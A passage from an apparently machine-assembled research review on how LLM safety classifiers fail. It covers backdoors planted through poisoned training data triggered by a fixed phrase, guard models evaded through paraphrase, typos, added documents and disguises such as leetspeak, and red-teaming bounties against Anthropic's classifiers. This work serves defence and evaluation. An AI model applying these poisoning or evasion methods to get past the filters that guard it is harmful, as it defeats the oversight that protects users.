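Correct labels on very similar texts made the backdoor harder to learn. When Bowers and colleagues added correctly labelled harmful examples containing near-copies of the phrase, they needed about 256 planted examples to make the backdoor reliable. They attribute this to the more difficult boundary the classifier had to learn. The result also fits the theorems, in which a wrong label is hardest to fit smoothly when correctly labelled examples are close by.

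Bowers and colleagues broadened the training data by adding correctly labelled prompt injections to 1% of the harmful and 1% of the harmless examples. This often restored the classifier's lost robustness to similar attacks, but 32 planted examples still created the backdoor. A developer who tested only known kinds of attack might therefore find the classifier robust and miss the backdoor.

Bowers and colleagues found much the same with Claude Haiku 4.5 and an internal Anthropic dataset. With 32 planted examples, 67 of 100 harmful test requests containing the phrase got through, and with 128, all 100 did. Attacks without the phrase did not become much more successful. The team ran each version only once and used fixed attacks, so human red-teamers might have noticed a weakness that these tests missed. They suggest that AI companies restrict access to classifier training data.

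The backdoor experiments did not vary training length, so it is unclear whether stopping earlier would have prevented the classifier from learning the backdoor. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, early stopping helped because networks learned the random wrong labels late. Planted errors all share one phrase, a simple pattern that a classifier may learn much sooner.

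## Tests with small changes to familiar inputs

A planted phrase is an extreme case of a small change that reverses a classifier's verdict, but ordinary rewording or a typo can also reverse it. Researchers test for this by changing an input slightly and comparing the classifier's verdicts before and after. As the fit tightens, reversals should become rarer if the accurate-boundary view is right and more common if the memorisation view is right. But most studies test only one finished version of each classifier, so they can show how stable its verdicts are but not how the fit affects that stability.

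### Paraphrases

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models with 1 to 9 billion weights: two sizes each of LLaMA Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A small language model answered prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for detecting hate speech. The same model then reworded the answers and judged whether each rewording kept the original meaning. The guard models scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the threshold.

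Pinneri and Louizos counted a flip whenever at least one paraphrase got the opposite label from the original. Flips occurred for 0.5% to 4% of the originals that a guard model had labelled safe, and for 59% to 80% of those it had labelled unsafe. Larger models were not consistently more stable. The larger LLaMA Guard flipped fewer of its unsafe labels than the smaller one, but the larger Granite Guardian flipped more.

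An attacker wants flips from unsafe to safe, but these figures probably overstate the danger. They count the most successful of several paraphrases and rely on the guard model's first label being correct, so some flips may undo a false alarm. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which raised LLaMA Guard's safety score from 0.21 to 0.90, but the new sentence permits authorized access. On a benchmark with human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs the judge accepted were close in meaning. The share is likely higher for sentences written as paraphrases, since most pairs in the benchmark were not meant to match.

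Pinneri and Louizos also checked some paraphrases by hand, including a set of polite refusals. LLaMA Guard gave "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average safety score of 0.96, close to the 0.999 it gave the standard refusal. After at least one prompt, however, the reworded refusal scored 0.98 lower than the standard one. All of these refusals are harmless, so the drop is a false alarm, but it shows that a classifier whose scores are stable on average can still reverse its classification in particular cases.

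### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. For n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, they computed a shared target p̂ and minimised

loss = (1/n) · Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

The training needs no human labels, because the target comes from the guard model's own scores. The choice of target matters a lot. When the target was the mean score, the models became more stable partly by rating almost everything safe, and their accuracy fell on BeaverTails, a separate set of responses with human safety labels.

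Their preferred target is the 25th percentile of the paraphrases' scores if a few are much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few are much lower, and the 40th if the scores are balanced. For example, with invented scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.95, the mean is 0.30 but the 25th percentile is 0.12, so training lowers the score of the one paraphrase that got through towards the others.

With this target, the average flip rate across three ranges of scores fell from 36% to 15%. The improvement is smaller at the actual threshold of 0.5, where the share of unsafe labels that flipped fell from an average of 68% to 45%, while the share of safe labels that flipped rose from 1.6% to 2.6%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The training also carried over to styles it had not included, such as legalese and pirate talk. Confidently unsafe labels flipped less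 often in all six models, but confidently safe labels flipped more often in three.

None of this involved fitting the labelled data more closely. Consistency training could loosen that fit, because when the only paraphrase with a different score is the one scored correctly, the model learns a wrong score for it. But the improvement suggests that fitting labelled examples had left the guard models needlessly sensitive to wording, and that a different training objective can reduce this sensitivity.

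### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Pinneri and Louizos report that consistency training reduced this error by up to 40%.

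The detailed results are less impressive. The largest reduction in error was about 35%, from 0.283 to 0.185, for the smaller LLaMA Guard. The error fell by 8% to 12% for the ShieldGemma models and rose for both Granite Guardian models, from 0.047 to 0.089 and from 0.087 to 0.127. Averaged over all six models, it fell by 11%.

Better calibration doesn't by itself make a classifier harder to evade. Temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration, divides the log-odds of each score, log(p/(1 − p)), by a constant. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69. Every score stays on the same side of 0.5, so no verdict changes. Temperature scaling cut the flip rate for ShieldGemma's mid-range scores from about 50% to 3%, but only because it moved many stable examples into that range.

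If longer training makes a classifier overconfident without changing the order of its scores, the classifier still lets through the same texts at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Typos and added documents

Some probes are sensitive to much smaller changes than a paraphrase. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos, capitals and end punctuation break linear probes that read a language model's activations at a single position in the text. Alderete and colleagues found that capitals also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built from whole language models. *Latent Undertow* fixed the problem by retraining the probe on random combinations of the changes, after which it had a detection rate between 94% and 98% for each kind of change, at a false-positive rate of 1%. This is another benefit of better coverage, since the retraining changed only the training examples, not the probe's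 design.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) left the request unchanged and added documents around it, as many systems do when they look up background material for an answer. The added documents reversed an average of 10.9% of verdicts on prompts and 8.4% on answers. Most reversals replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. One of the guard models tested was the second most stable on prompts but the least stable on answers, so stability in one task is a poor guide to stability in another. The guard models came from different developers and differed in many ways besides how closely they fit their training data.

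Ordinary test sets can miss this kind of weakness. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) describes how a detector of malicious scripts can do well on held-out scripts but miss rewritten versions that behave the same way.

### Noise in the embedding

The smoothness theorems use the Lipschitz constant to limit how fast a score can change as its numerical input changes. Adding noise to an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text, is closer to that setting than rewording the text is. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen language models. They then added noise to the test comments' embeddings to imitate a developer updating the language model but keeping the old classifier.

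One paper reports that noise with σ = 0.02 lowered a classifier's ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The classifier made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a developer who monitored confidence alone might not notice the failure.

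The paper describes this noise as a shift of about 1 degree, but that does not match its formula for random noise. Each embedding has a length of 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in every coordinate. The smaller model's embeddings have 896 coordinates, so the total length of the noise is about

σ · √d = 0.02 · √896 ≈ 0.60

Random noise in that many dimensions is almost at right angles to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, or about 33 degrees for the other model, whose embeddings have 1,024 coordinates. Noise of 0.02 per coordinate is a large change because a typical coordinate is only about 0.03 in size.

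The study also tests a kind of drift that adds one fixed vector of length σ to every embedding, for which an angle of about 1 degree would be correct. This drift should barely affect ROC-AUC, because it would move all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost unchanged. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that every kind of drift they tried reduced ROC-AUC to roughly 50% at the largest setting. Their formulas don't explain this result for the fixed vector, so it needs replication.

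Sahoo and colleagues used a single strength of regularisation, so they did not vary how tightly the classifier fit its training data. The noise they added to embeddings is also a poor model of an attack, because an attacker can change an embedding only by changing the text. The study is more relevant to developers who update their models, although its updates are simulated. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* tested real fine-tuning of guard models on harmless data and found that Granite Guardian's refusal rate dropped from 85% to 0%.

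### Certifying a whole region

Testing with random noise checks only some of the points near an input, while formal verification tries to prove that every point in a region gets the right verdict. *Beyond Red-Teaming* applies formal verification to three toxicity classifiers built from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The final layer of each classifier takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of an embedding x, using weights w, then adds a constant b and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

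The researchers collected the embeddings of 10,000 harmful ToxiGen prompts and drew a box around them, using the lowest value l and the highest value u in each direction. They first rotated the axes to make the box tighter. The lowest total anywhere in the box is

lowest total = Σ min(wᵢ·lᵢ, wᵢ·uᵢ) + b

This formula uses the lowest-scoring end of the box in each direction, which gives the lowest-scoring corner without checking the others. If that corner scores above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box; otherwise, the corner is a counterexample.

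A classifier can fit every known example and still fail this check. Suppose the total is 2x₁ − x₂, the score is the sigmoid of that total, and two harmful examples lie at (0, −1) and (2, 1). They score 0.73 and 0.95, so a threshold of 0.5 catches both. But the smallest box around them also contains the corner (0, 1), which scores only 0.27.

All three classifiers failed, both with a single box and with several smaller boxes around clusters of similar prompts. The results for the smaller boxes show that at least one contained a counterexample, but not how many did. Failure was certain with the single box because some of the harmful prompts inside it already scored below the threshold.

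| Classifier | ROC-AUC | Threshold | Lowest score of a known harmful prompt | Estimated share of harmful region flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.956 | 0.48 | 0.070 | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.994 | 0.80 | 0.003 | 80% |

The known prompts with low scores are real text that anyone could find by running the classifier on the dataset, but the worst corner may not correspond to any text. Language models produce only some of the possible embeddings, and a corner where thousands of coordinates take extreme values at once could be far from any embedding they produce. *Beyond Red-Teaming* acknowledges that nobody can convert such a point back into a prompt.

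Even a successful certificate might cover few of the prompts attackers send. For the Llama classifier, a box built from 9,900 harmful prompts contained only 23% of new ones.

The last column of the table comes from a different method, which models the harmful embeddings as one or more bell-shaped clouds and estimates how much of those clouds the classifier flags. GPT-2 did best on this measure, although it was the worst at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The classifiers had different thresholds, and the researchers had to use a simpler cloud shape for Llama, so this result may not mean that accuracy and stability conflict. The classifiers also differ in size and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fit.

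A certificate for actual words would be easier to interpret. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a method that makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces some words in each with words of similar meaning, and takes the most common verdict. This can guarantee that the verdict stays the same when a few words are replaced, but not when the whole text is rewritten.

### How far a disguise moves the activations

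Zenity Labs' *Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers* reports that the further a disguise such as leetspeak or lookalike letters moves a prompt's activations in a prompt-injection classifier, the more likely the prompt is to get past it. The post gives no correlation figures, and Zenity sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that existing filters are weak. An earlier Zenity Labs post, *The Geometry of Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, shows successful attacks close to harmless prompts in activation space, so where the activations end up probably matters too.

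Zenity Labs then took attacks that the open classifier Prompt Guard 2 had missed and trained it to represent them more like the attacks it had caught. Detection of attacks from the same dataset rose from about 30% to 99.2%. But harmless inputs also began to get very high scores, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% another classifier did better on other datasets. Of the experiments with small changes, this one comes closest to testing a tighter fit to attack examples, and much of the apparent gain disappeared when few false positives were allowed. However, the training also added data and used a new objective, so the results can't be attributed to tighter fit alone.

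### Comparing flip rates at different levels of fit

Researchers could run a paraphrase test on successive checkpoints of one classifier, but flip rates alone would be misleading, even at equal false-positive rates. The flip rate is the share of harmful texts caught in their original wording that the classifier misses after paraphrasing. A better classifier catches more borderline texts, which are easier to flip, so its flip rate can be higher.

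The share of all reworded harmful texts that get through is a better measure of evasion than the flip rate, which counts only texts the classifier caught before rewording. Suppose an early checkpoint catches 80 of 100 harmful texts and misses 8 of those after rewording, a flip rate of 10%. A later checkpoint catches 95 and misses 14 of those after rewording, a flip rate of about 15%. If the texts each checkpoint originally missed still get through after rewording, the early checkpoint lets through 28 of the 100 reworded texts and the later one lets through 19. The later checkpoint is therefore harder to evade, although its flip rate is higher.

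Such a study could also test paraphrases of training examples separately from paraphrases of new examples. If longer training caused memorisation, the extra misses should appear first among paraphrases of harmful training examples that were mislabelled as harmless.

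## Tests on datasets and attacks the classifier has not seen

Paraphrasing a prompt or adding a typo leaves it close to text the classifier was trained on. In use, classifiers also receive text from sources their developers never collected. The shift gap is the extra error on this text. Most of the evidence on this gap concerns dataset quirks, where a classifier fits a pattern that holds in its training datasets but not in other text.

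### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. Fomin works at Zenity, an AI security company.

The main measure was ROC-AUC (AUC), the share of malicious-harmless pairs that the probe ranks correctly. Fomin first used cross-validation, which splits the pooled data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Fomin also tested the probes on the official test sets that come with six of the datasets. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained on all the datasets but one, tested on that one, and repeated this for every dataset.

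| Test | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.996 | 4 |
| Official test sets of six training datasets | 0.997 | 3 |
| Datasets left out of training | 0.912 | 88 |

Nearly all of the drop is a shift gap rather than textbook overfitting. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so even a probe that ranked its training examples perfectly would have a generalisation gap of at most 0.004. The standard check on held-out examples would not have revealed the problem.

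The drop in accuracy varied a lot between datasets. Accuracy on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, was 99.5% when the probe had trained on other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it had not. On SafeGuard, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, so the differences are approximate. Probes on three other language models also had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation, but between 0.829 and 0.920 on unseen datasets.

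Part of the drop in AUC may come from how Fomin combined the results. A different probe scored each left-out dataset, and the probes' scores were not on the same scale, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Pooling such scores can rank a benign example from one dataset above an attack from another, even if each probe ranks its own dataset well. But some probes also ranked examples badly within a single dataset. The AUC was only 0.655 on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables.

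### Dataset shortcuts

Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. For example, every email from the company Enron in the collection is harmless, so a probe can get them all right by recognising their style, without learning anything about attacks. A feature like this is called a dataset shortcut. The activations contain plenty of information that could serve as shortcuts. A classifier trained on them to identify a prompt's source dataset was right 89% to 97% of the time, compared with about 6% by guessing.

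To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, of which only a few are active for any one text. A linear probe gives each feature a weight. Fomin trained the probe on all the datasets, then again with each one left out, and compared the weights. The retention of feature j is

retention = min over i of ( weight of j without dataset i / weight of j with all datasets )

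Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 0.2 when the first, second and third datasets are left out in turn. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.1, so its retention is 0.1. Almost all of its weight came from the third dataset.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) in Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend on the cutoff. For the Llama model, the share is 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is useless elsewhere. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose its weight when that dataset is left out.

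Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have looked like good attack detectors. A role-play cue, for example, could predict attacks as long as most role-play prompts in the training data are jailbreaks, but fail on prompts from people writing fiction. An attacker could also evade a classifier that relies on this cue by dropping the role-play and keeping the request. Tsipras and colleagues described this kind of weak cue.

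However, shortcuts may not cause the whole shift gap. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe, average AUC on unseen datasets changed by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

### Remedies and more flexible classifiers

Fomin tried seven remedies, and none closed the gap. Giving small datasets more weight in training slightly reduced average performance on unseen datasets, and balancing the classes changed almost nothing. Training the representation so that a second network couldn't tell the datasets apart gained 0.4 points, though the effect varied widely between datasets. Removing the shortcut features from the Gemma probe gained 0.7 points.

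Deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best predict the source dataset lowered average performance by 1.75 points, while deleting random directions made no difference. The deletion should have helped if these directions held only information about the source. Detection of malicious emails in one dataset rose by 21 points, but detection of instructions hidden in tool results fell by 34. The probe apparently uses some of the same directions to recognise both datasets and attacks, so it may not be possible to remove the dataset information without also weakening attack detection.

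Fomin did not vary the regularisation of the probe, which would be a simple way to test whether a closer fit makes this worse. Fomin did compare the linear probe with a small neural network, which can fit its training data more closely. The network had a lower AUC on unseen datasets (0.841 compared with 0.912), which seems to support the memorisation view.

The accuracy figures are less clear. The network was more accurate than the linear probe on 11 of the 17 left-out datasets (Fomin merged two of the 18) and less accurate on four. Its average accuracy was 1.7 points lower, but one dataset of malicious emails more than accounts for that gap. The network caught 46% of the attacks in that dataset, and the linear probe caught 71%. Fomin also doesn't report how closely either classifier fitted its training data. The comparison is at most weak evidence that flexibility hurts.

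The coverage of the training data had a clearer effect. Only two of the 18 datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, are collections of plain harmful requests. When Fomin left them out of training one at a time, the probe caught 71% of these requests on average, compared with 45% when both were left out.

### Ten guard models on new prompts

Fomin controlled the probes' training data. Someone testing a published guard model usually can't, so they have to find prompts the model is unlikely to have seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly. Young suggests that it had overfitted to public benchmarks or that its training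 data contained the public test prompts (benchmark contamination).

Young states that the test set has 1,445 prompts, but the rows of the dataset table add up to 1,545. A later table of errors suggests that 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, were left out of the test, which would explain the difference.

A more serious problem is that the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that flags almost nothing classifies nearly all harmless prompts correctly, so it scores much higher on the public set even if it has learned nothing from public data. Young's published percentages allow an estimate of accuracy on harmful prompts alone, assuming that each model did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general. All figures are percentages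 of prompts classified correctly.

| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts (estimate) | Harmful new prompts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91 | 30 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 85 | 38 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 83 | 44 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 49 | 23 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 49 | 19 |
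| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 59 | 50 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 33 | 25 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 50 | 49 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 22 | 19 |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop shrinks from 26 points to about 3. But Qwen3Guard-8B's drop is slightly larger than Young reported, so the mix of prompts doesn't explain it.

### Whether the drop is overfitting

The new prompts are also subtler. One of Young's public examples asks for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, while one of the new examples comes from someone who claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get access to the vendor database. A real supplier might send the same message, so a classifier given only the prompt can't determine whether it is harmful. Across all the models, 96.8% of verdicts on prompts with this kind of business framing were wrong. A classifier that had never seen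 a public benchmark would probably also do worse on these prompts than on the public ones.

Young did not measure contamination, and acknowledges that the drop could reflect distribution shift or real differences in ability. Some contamination is plausible, since the public jailbreaks include ones collected in 2022 and 2023, before many of these guard models existed. But one of Young's experiments gives some evidence against Qwen3Guard having memorised surface patterns. When Young put the same prompts into seven instruction templates, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point, while ShieldGemma-2B's varied by 21. This evidence is limited because the templates changed only the instructions around the prompts.

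Young recommends choosing guard models by how well they generalise, and ranks Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B best because its accuracy dropped the least between public and new prompts, by 6.5 points. But its overall accuracy was only 55.5%, and it got a third of the harmless prompts wrong. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict. The newer Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B dropped by 38 points, yet it scored within 3 points of the older model on the new prompts, well within the margin of error of about 8 points. It was also far better on the public prompts and on harmless ones. A model can have a small drop because it does badly on familiar data, so the miss rate on new prompts is what matters for evasion.

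### Model size

In two families, the smaller guard model had higher overall accuracy than the larger one, but the larger one had a smaller estimated drop on new harmful prompts. ShieldGemma-9B fell by about 9 points and ShieldGemma-2B by about 26, while LlamaGuard-3-8B fell by about 3 and LlamaGuard-3-1B by about 9. This is evidence against Young's conjecture that small models may overfit less, or that large ones may memorise more of the benchmarks, because the larger models should then lose more on new prompts.

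LlamaGuard-3-1B caught far more of the new harmful prompts than the larger version did, but it also wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts, while the larger version flagged 3%. These figures don't show which model would catch more harmful prompts if both had the same false-positive rate.

The size experiments in Constitutional Classifiers are better evidence. They held the training data and false-positive limits fixed, and the larger classifiers had smaller gaps on held-out attacks. Fomin's probes suggest a similar but less regular pattern. AUC on unseen datasets rose from 0.829 with a 2-billion-weight Qwen model to 0.845 with a 4-billion-weight one, but was about the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. These results don't support using a smaller model to avoid overfitting.

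### A detector tested on a different task

Neves and colleagues report an even larger drop. While evaluating their own detector, GuardNet, they also tested a published detector from the company ProtectAI. Its F1 was 1.000 on their 50 synthetic prompts, which may overlap with public data, and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench that they considered unseen. They call this drop evidence of memorisation.

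The ProtectAI detector was built to find prompt injections, and the harmful half of the JailbreakBench set consists of plain harmful requests. Fomin tested the same detector on separate categories. At a false-positive rate of 4%, it caught every attempt to extract a password and 74% of jailbreaks, but none of the plain harmful requests. Someone who asks openly for malware isn't trying to override any instructions, so the request isn't a prompt injection. The zero detection rate is therefore mainly due to a mismatch between the detector's task and the test. The detector may also have memorised public attacks, but we can't tell from this test.

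The F1 of zero also depends on the threshold. Neves and colleagues describe it as the best F1 over a range of thresholds, but on a set that is half harmful, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives an F1 of 0.667, so their range evidently didn't go that low. The AUC of 0.600 is more informative. It means the detector ranked harmful requests above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance.

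GuardNet's F1 fell from 0.92 on the synthetic prompts to 0.714 on JailbreakBench, where it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 only a little lower. Both F1 scores use the best threshold for each set, so the drop doesn't come from applying a threshold chosen on one set to the other. Its AUC also fell, from 0.947 to 0.747.

Developers of guard models mean quite different things by "unsafe", so these models are often tested on content they weren't built to catch. At a 3% false-positive rate for both classifiers, Llama Guard 3 caught 97% of Fomin's plain harmful requests and the linear probe caught 64%. But Llama Guard caught 27% of the instructions hidden in emails and other documents, while the probe caught 60%. A tester should check that a classifier was meant to catch the content in question before blaming a low score on overfitting.

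### Rules that differ from the training categories

Some classifiers take the rule as input along with the text, instead of relying on a fixed definition of harm. *Shieldstral*, from the French company Mistral, takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and answers with a single token. Its developers tested it on rules they had designed separately from the training categories. The test texts come in pairs, where one text breaks the rule in question and the other breaks a related rule. For example, if the question is about physical violence, the second text might be about kidnapping, and a classifier that flags anything harmful would wrongly flag it.

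*Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 91.3% for its model on this test. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which also receives the rule at run time but reasons about it before answering, scored 94.1%. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports 91.8% for Nemotron-3.5-Safety-4B, which also reasons first. Reasoning may help with unfamiliar rules, but the OpenAI model is also nearly seven times the size of Shieldstral. The rules were also not completely new, because 10 of the 12 broad test categories have a loose counterpart among the training categories, though no detailed test category matches one exactly.

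The developers also compared versions trained on different data. The table gives results on Aegis 2.0, a public dataset, and on a validation set of new rules. The false-alarm rates are estimates from the published precision and recall.

| Training data | F1 on Aegis 2.0 | Violations of new rules caught | False alarms on new rules (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 88.5% | 46% | 8% |
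| Public datasets and generated rules | 87.1% | 95% | 50% |
| Weighted merge of both versions and an untuned assistant | 88.0% | 86% | 12% |

The version that did best on the public dataset missed more than half of the violations of new rules. Adding 4.4 million generated training examples, each about one of two similar rules, raised the share of violations caught to 95% but made the classifier flag about half of the texts that broke a different rule. Averaging the weights of the two versions, with a small contribution from the ordinary assistant model, kept most of the benefit and removed most of the false alarms.

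A better score on familiar data went with worse results on new rules, but only because the training data differed. When the developers kept the data fixed and changed the number of trained weights, full fine-tuning and LoRA had F1 scores within a point of each other on both Aegis 2.0 and the new rules, so there was no sign that training more weights harmed generalisation. The same language models wrote the generated training examples and this validation set, so the two are similar in style. The developers used different models for the final test.

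Shieldstral did less well in an independent test. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and gave several models the network's written rules. Of 1,000 random posts, 2.7% broke the rules. Shieldstral caught 96% of these but flagged 34% of all posts, so only 7% of the posts it flagged were real violations. A general-purpose Mistral model caught 88% of the violations, about two fewer posts, and flagged only 10% of all posts. Shieldstral's problem here was false alarms rather than missed violations. But to reduce its false alarms to the Mistral model's level, its operator would have to raise the threshold, and it would then catch fewer violations.

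Given Bluesky's rules, Llama Guard 4 caught 50% of the violations and flagged 7.5% of the random posts. Llama 4 Scout, the general model it was derived from, caught 83% and flagged 6.7%. Llama Guard 4 did worse on both measures, so a different threshold would not have closed the gap. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a fixed list of harms made the model harder to steer towards other rules. The result is some of the most direct evidence that fitting one definition of harm can reduce performance on another, although Llama Guard 4 is also smaller than Scout, and social media posts are very different from the chatbot traffic it was built for.

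### Isolating overfitting

To find out whether a closer fit to the training data makes a classifier fail on unseen data, researchers would need to know exactly what it was trained on, test it on familiar and unfamiliar prompts of equal difficulty, and vary how closely it fits that data. Young's comparison meets none of these conditions. Fomin's meets the first and could meet the other two with little extra work.

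The easiest way to make both tests equally difficult is to use the same prompts. One probe would train on the other datasets plus part of Mosscap, and a second on the other datasets alone. Both would then classify the same held-out Mosscap prompts, so prompt difficulty couldn't explain any difference in their results. To measure contamination, researchers can put half of the test prompts into the training data and compare results on the two halves.

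Researchers could then repeat this with, say, six strengths of regularisation. For 17 datasets, that means training 102 probes without the target dataset and 102 with it. Each takes minutes to train. Researchers should set each probe's threshold on harmless prompts from the training datasets and also report its false alarms on the unseen dataset, since Fomin's results show that thresholds often don't carry over.

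As with flip rates, a growing gap in miss rates between familiar and unseen prompts would not be enough to show harm, because the classifier could also be missing fewer of the unseen prompts. If a closer fit made it miss more of them, but only in datasets whose style resembles the harmless training data, the likely cause would be dataset shortcuts.

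## Red-teaming of classifiers built for deployment

Red-teamers can adjust each attack to a classifier's responses, which a fixed dataset doesn't allow. The most detailed public results come from Anthropic, which tested its own classifiers. These were trained mainly on generated examples, many of them disguised attacks, so the results apply to classifiers fitted to attack examples. The red-teamers didn't test looser and tighter fits of the same classifier. But they did attack systems that had similar refusal rates and read different text, which helps separate the effect of fit from that of the text available to the classifier.

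### What human attackers add

A fixed test measures the share of known attacks that get past a classifier, while an adaptive test measures how much effort it takes to find a new attack that works. Two classifiers can do equally well on a fixed test and very differently on an adaptive one, for instance if the attacks that one classifier misses all share a simple disguise that a red-teamer can notice and reuse.

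Human testers also attack the whole system. In Anthropic's first bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks may overfit to a limited set of test cases. Developers' choices can cause this even if the classifier hasn't overfit its training data.

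An attack also has to give the attacker a useful answer, and disguises can make the protected model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Under two attacks that had got past earlier classifiers, it scored 49% and 32.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

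Anthropic therefore grades the answers that red-teamers obtain. Language models list the details a harmful answer should contain, based on what an unguarded model writes, and check how many appear in each answer. In the main measure, an answer counts if it scores at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Red-teamers had to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took part, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent a mean total of 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

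Red-teamers extracted some harmful information, but no report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no red-teamer got more than six of the ten.

If the chance of success were the same in every hour, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours would imply, with 95% confidence, a rate below about one per 1,600 hours. But red-teamers learn as they go, and an expert may accomplish as much in one hour as a beginner does in many.

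A bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary chat traffic. A classifier that blocks so much is hard to evade whether or not it has learned an accurate boundary. The red-teamers in this bounty did not attack the later chemical-weapons version, a different classifier that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

In its announcement, Anthropic says the later version was similarly robust and cites automated tests. Anthropic later reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. This is a large improvement, but the test measures error under distribution shift. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming and the 0.38-point increase in refusals come from different systems, so they don't show that one classifier both withstood red-teaming and added few refusals.

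### Reading the whole exchange

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues used human red-teaming to compare two systems at a much lower refusal rate, with each system's thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The first resembled the original design, with an input classifier for the prompt and a smaller output classifier for the answer. The second had a single exchange classifier that reads the prompt and answer together.

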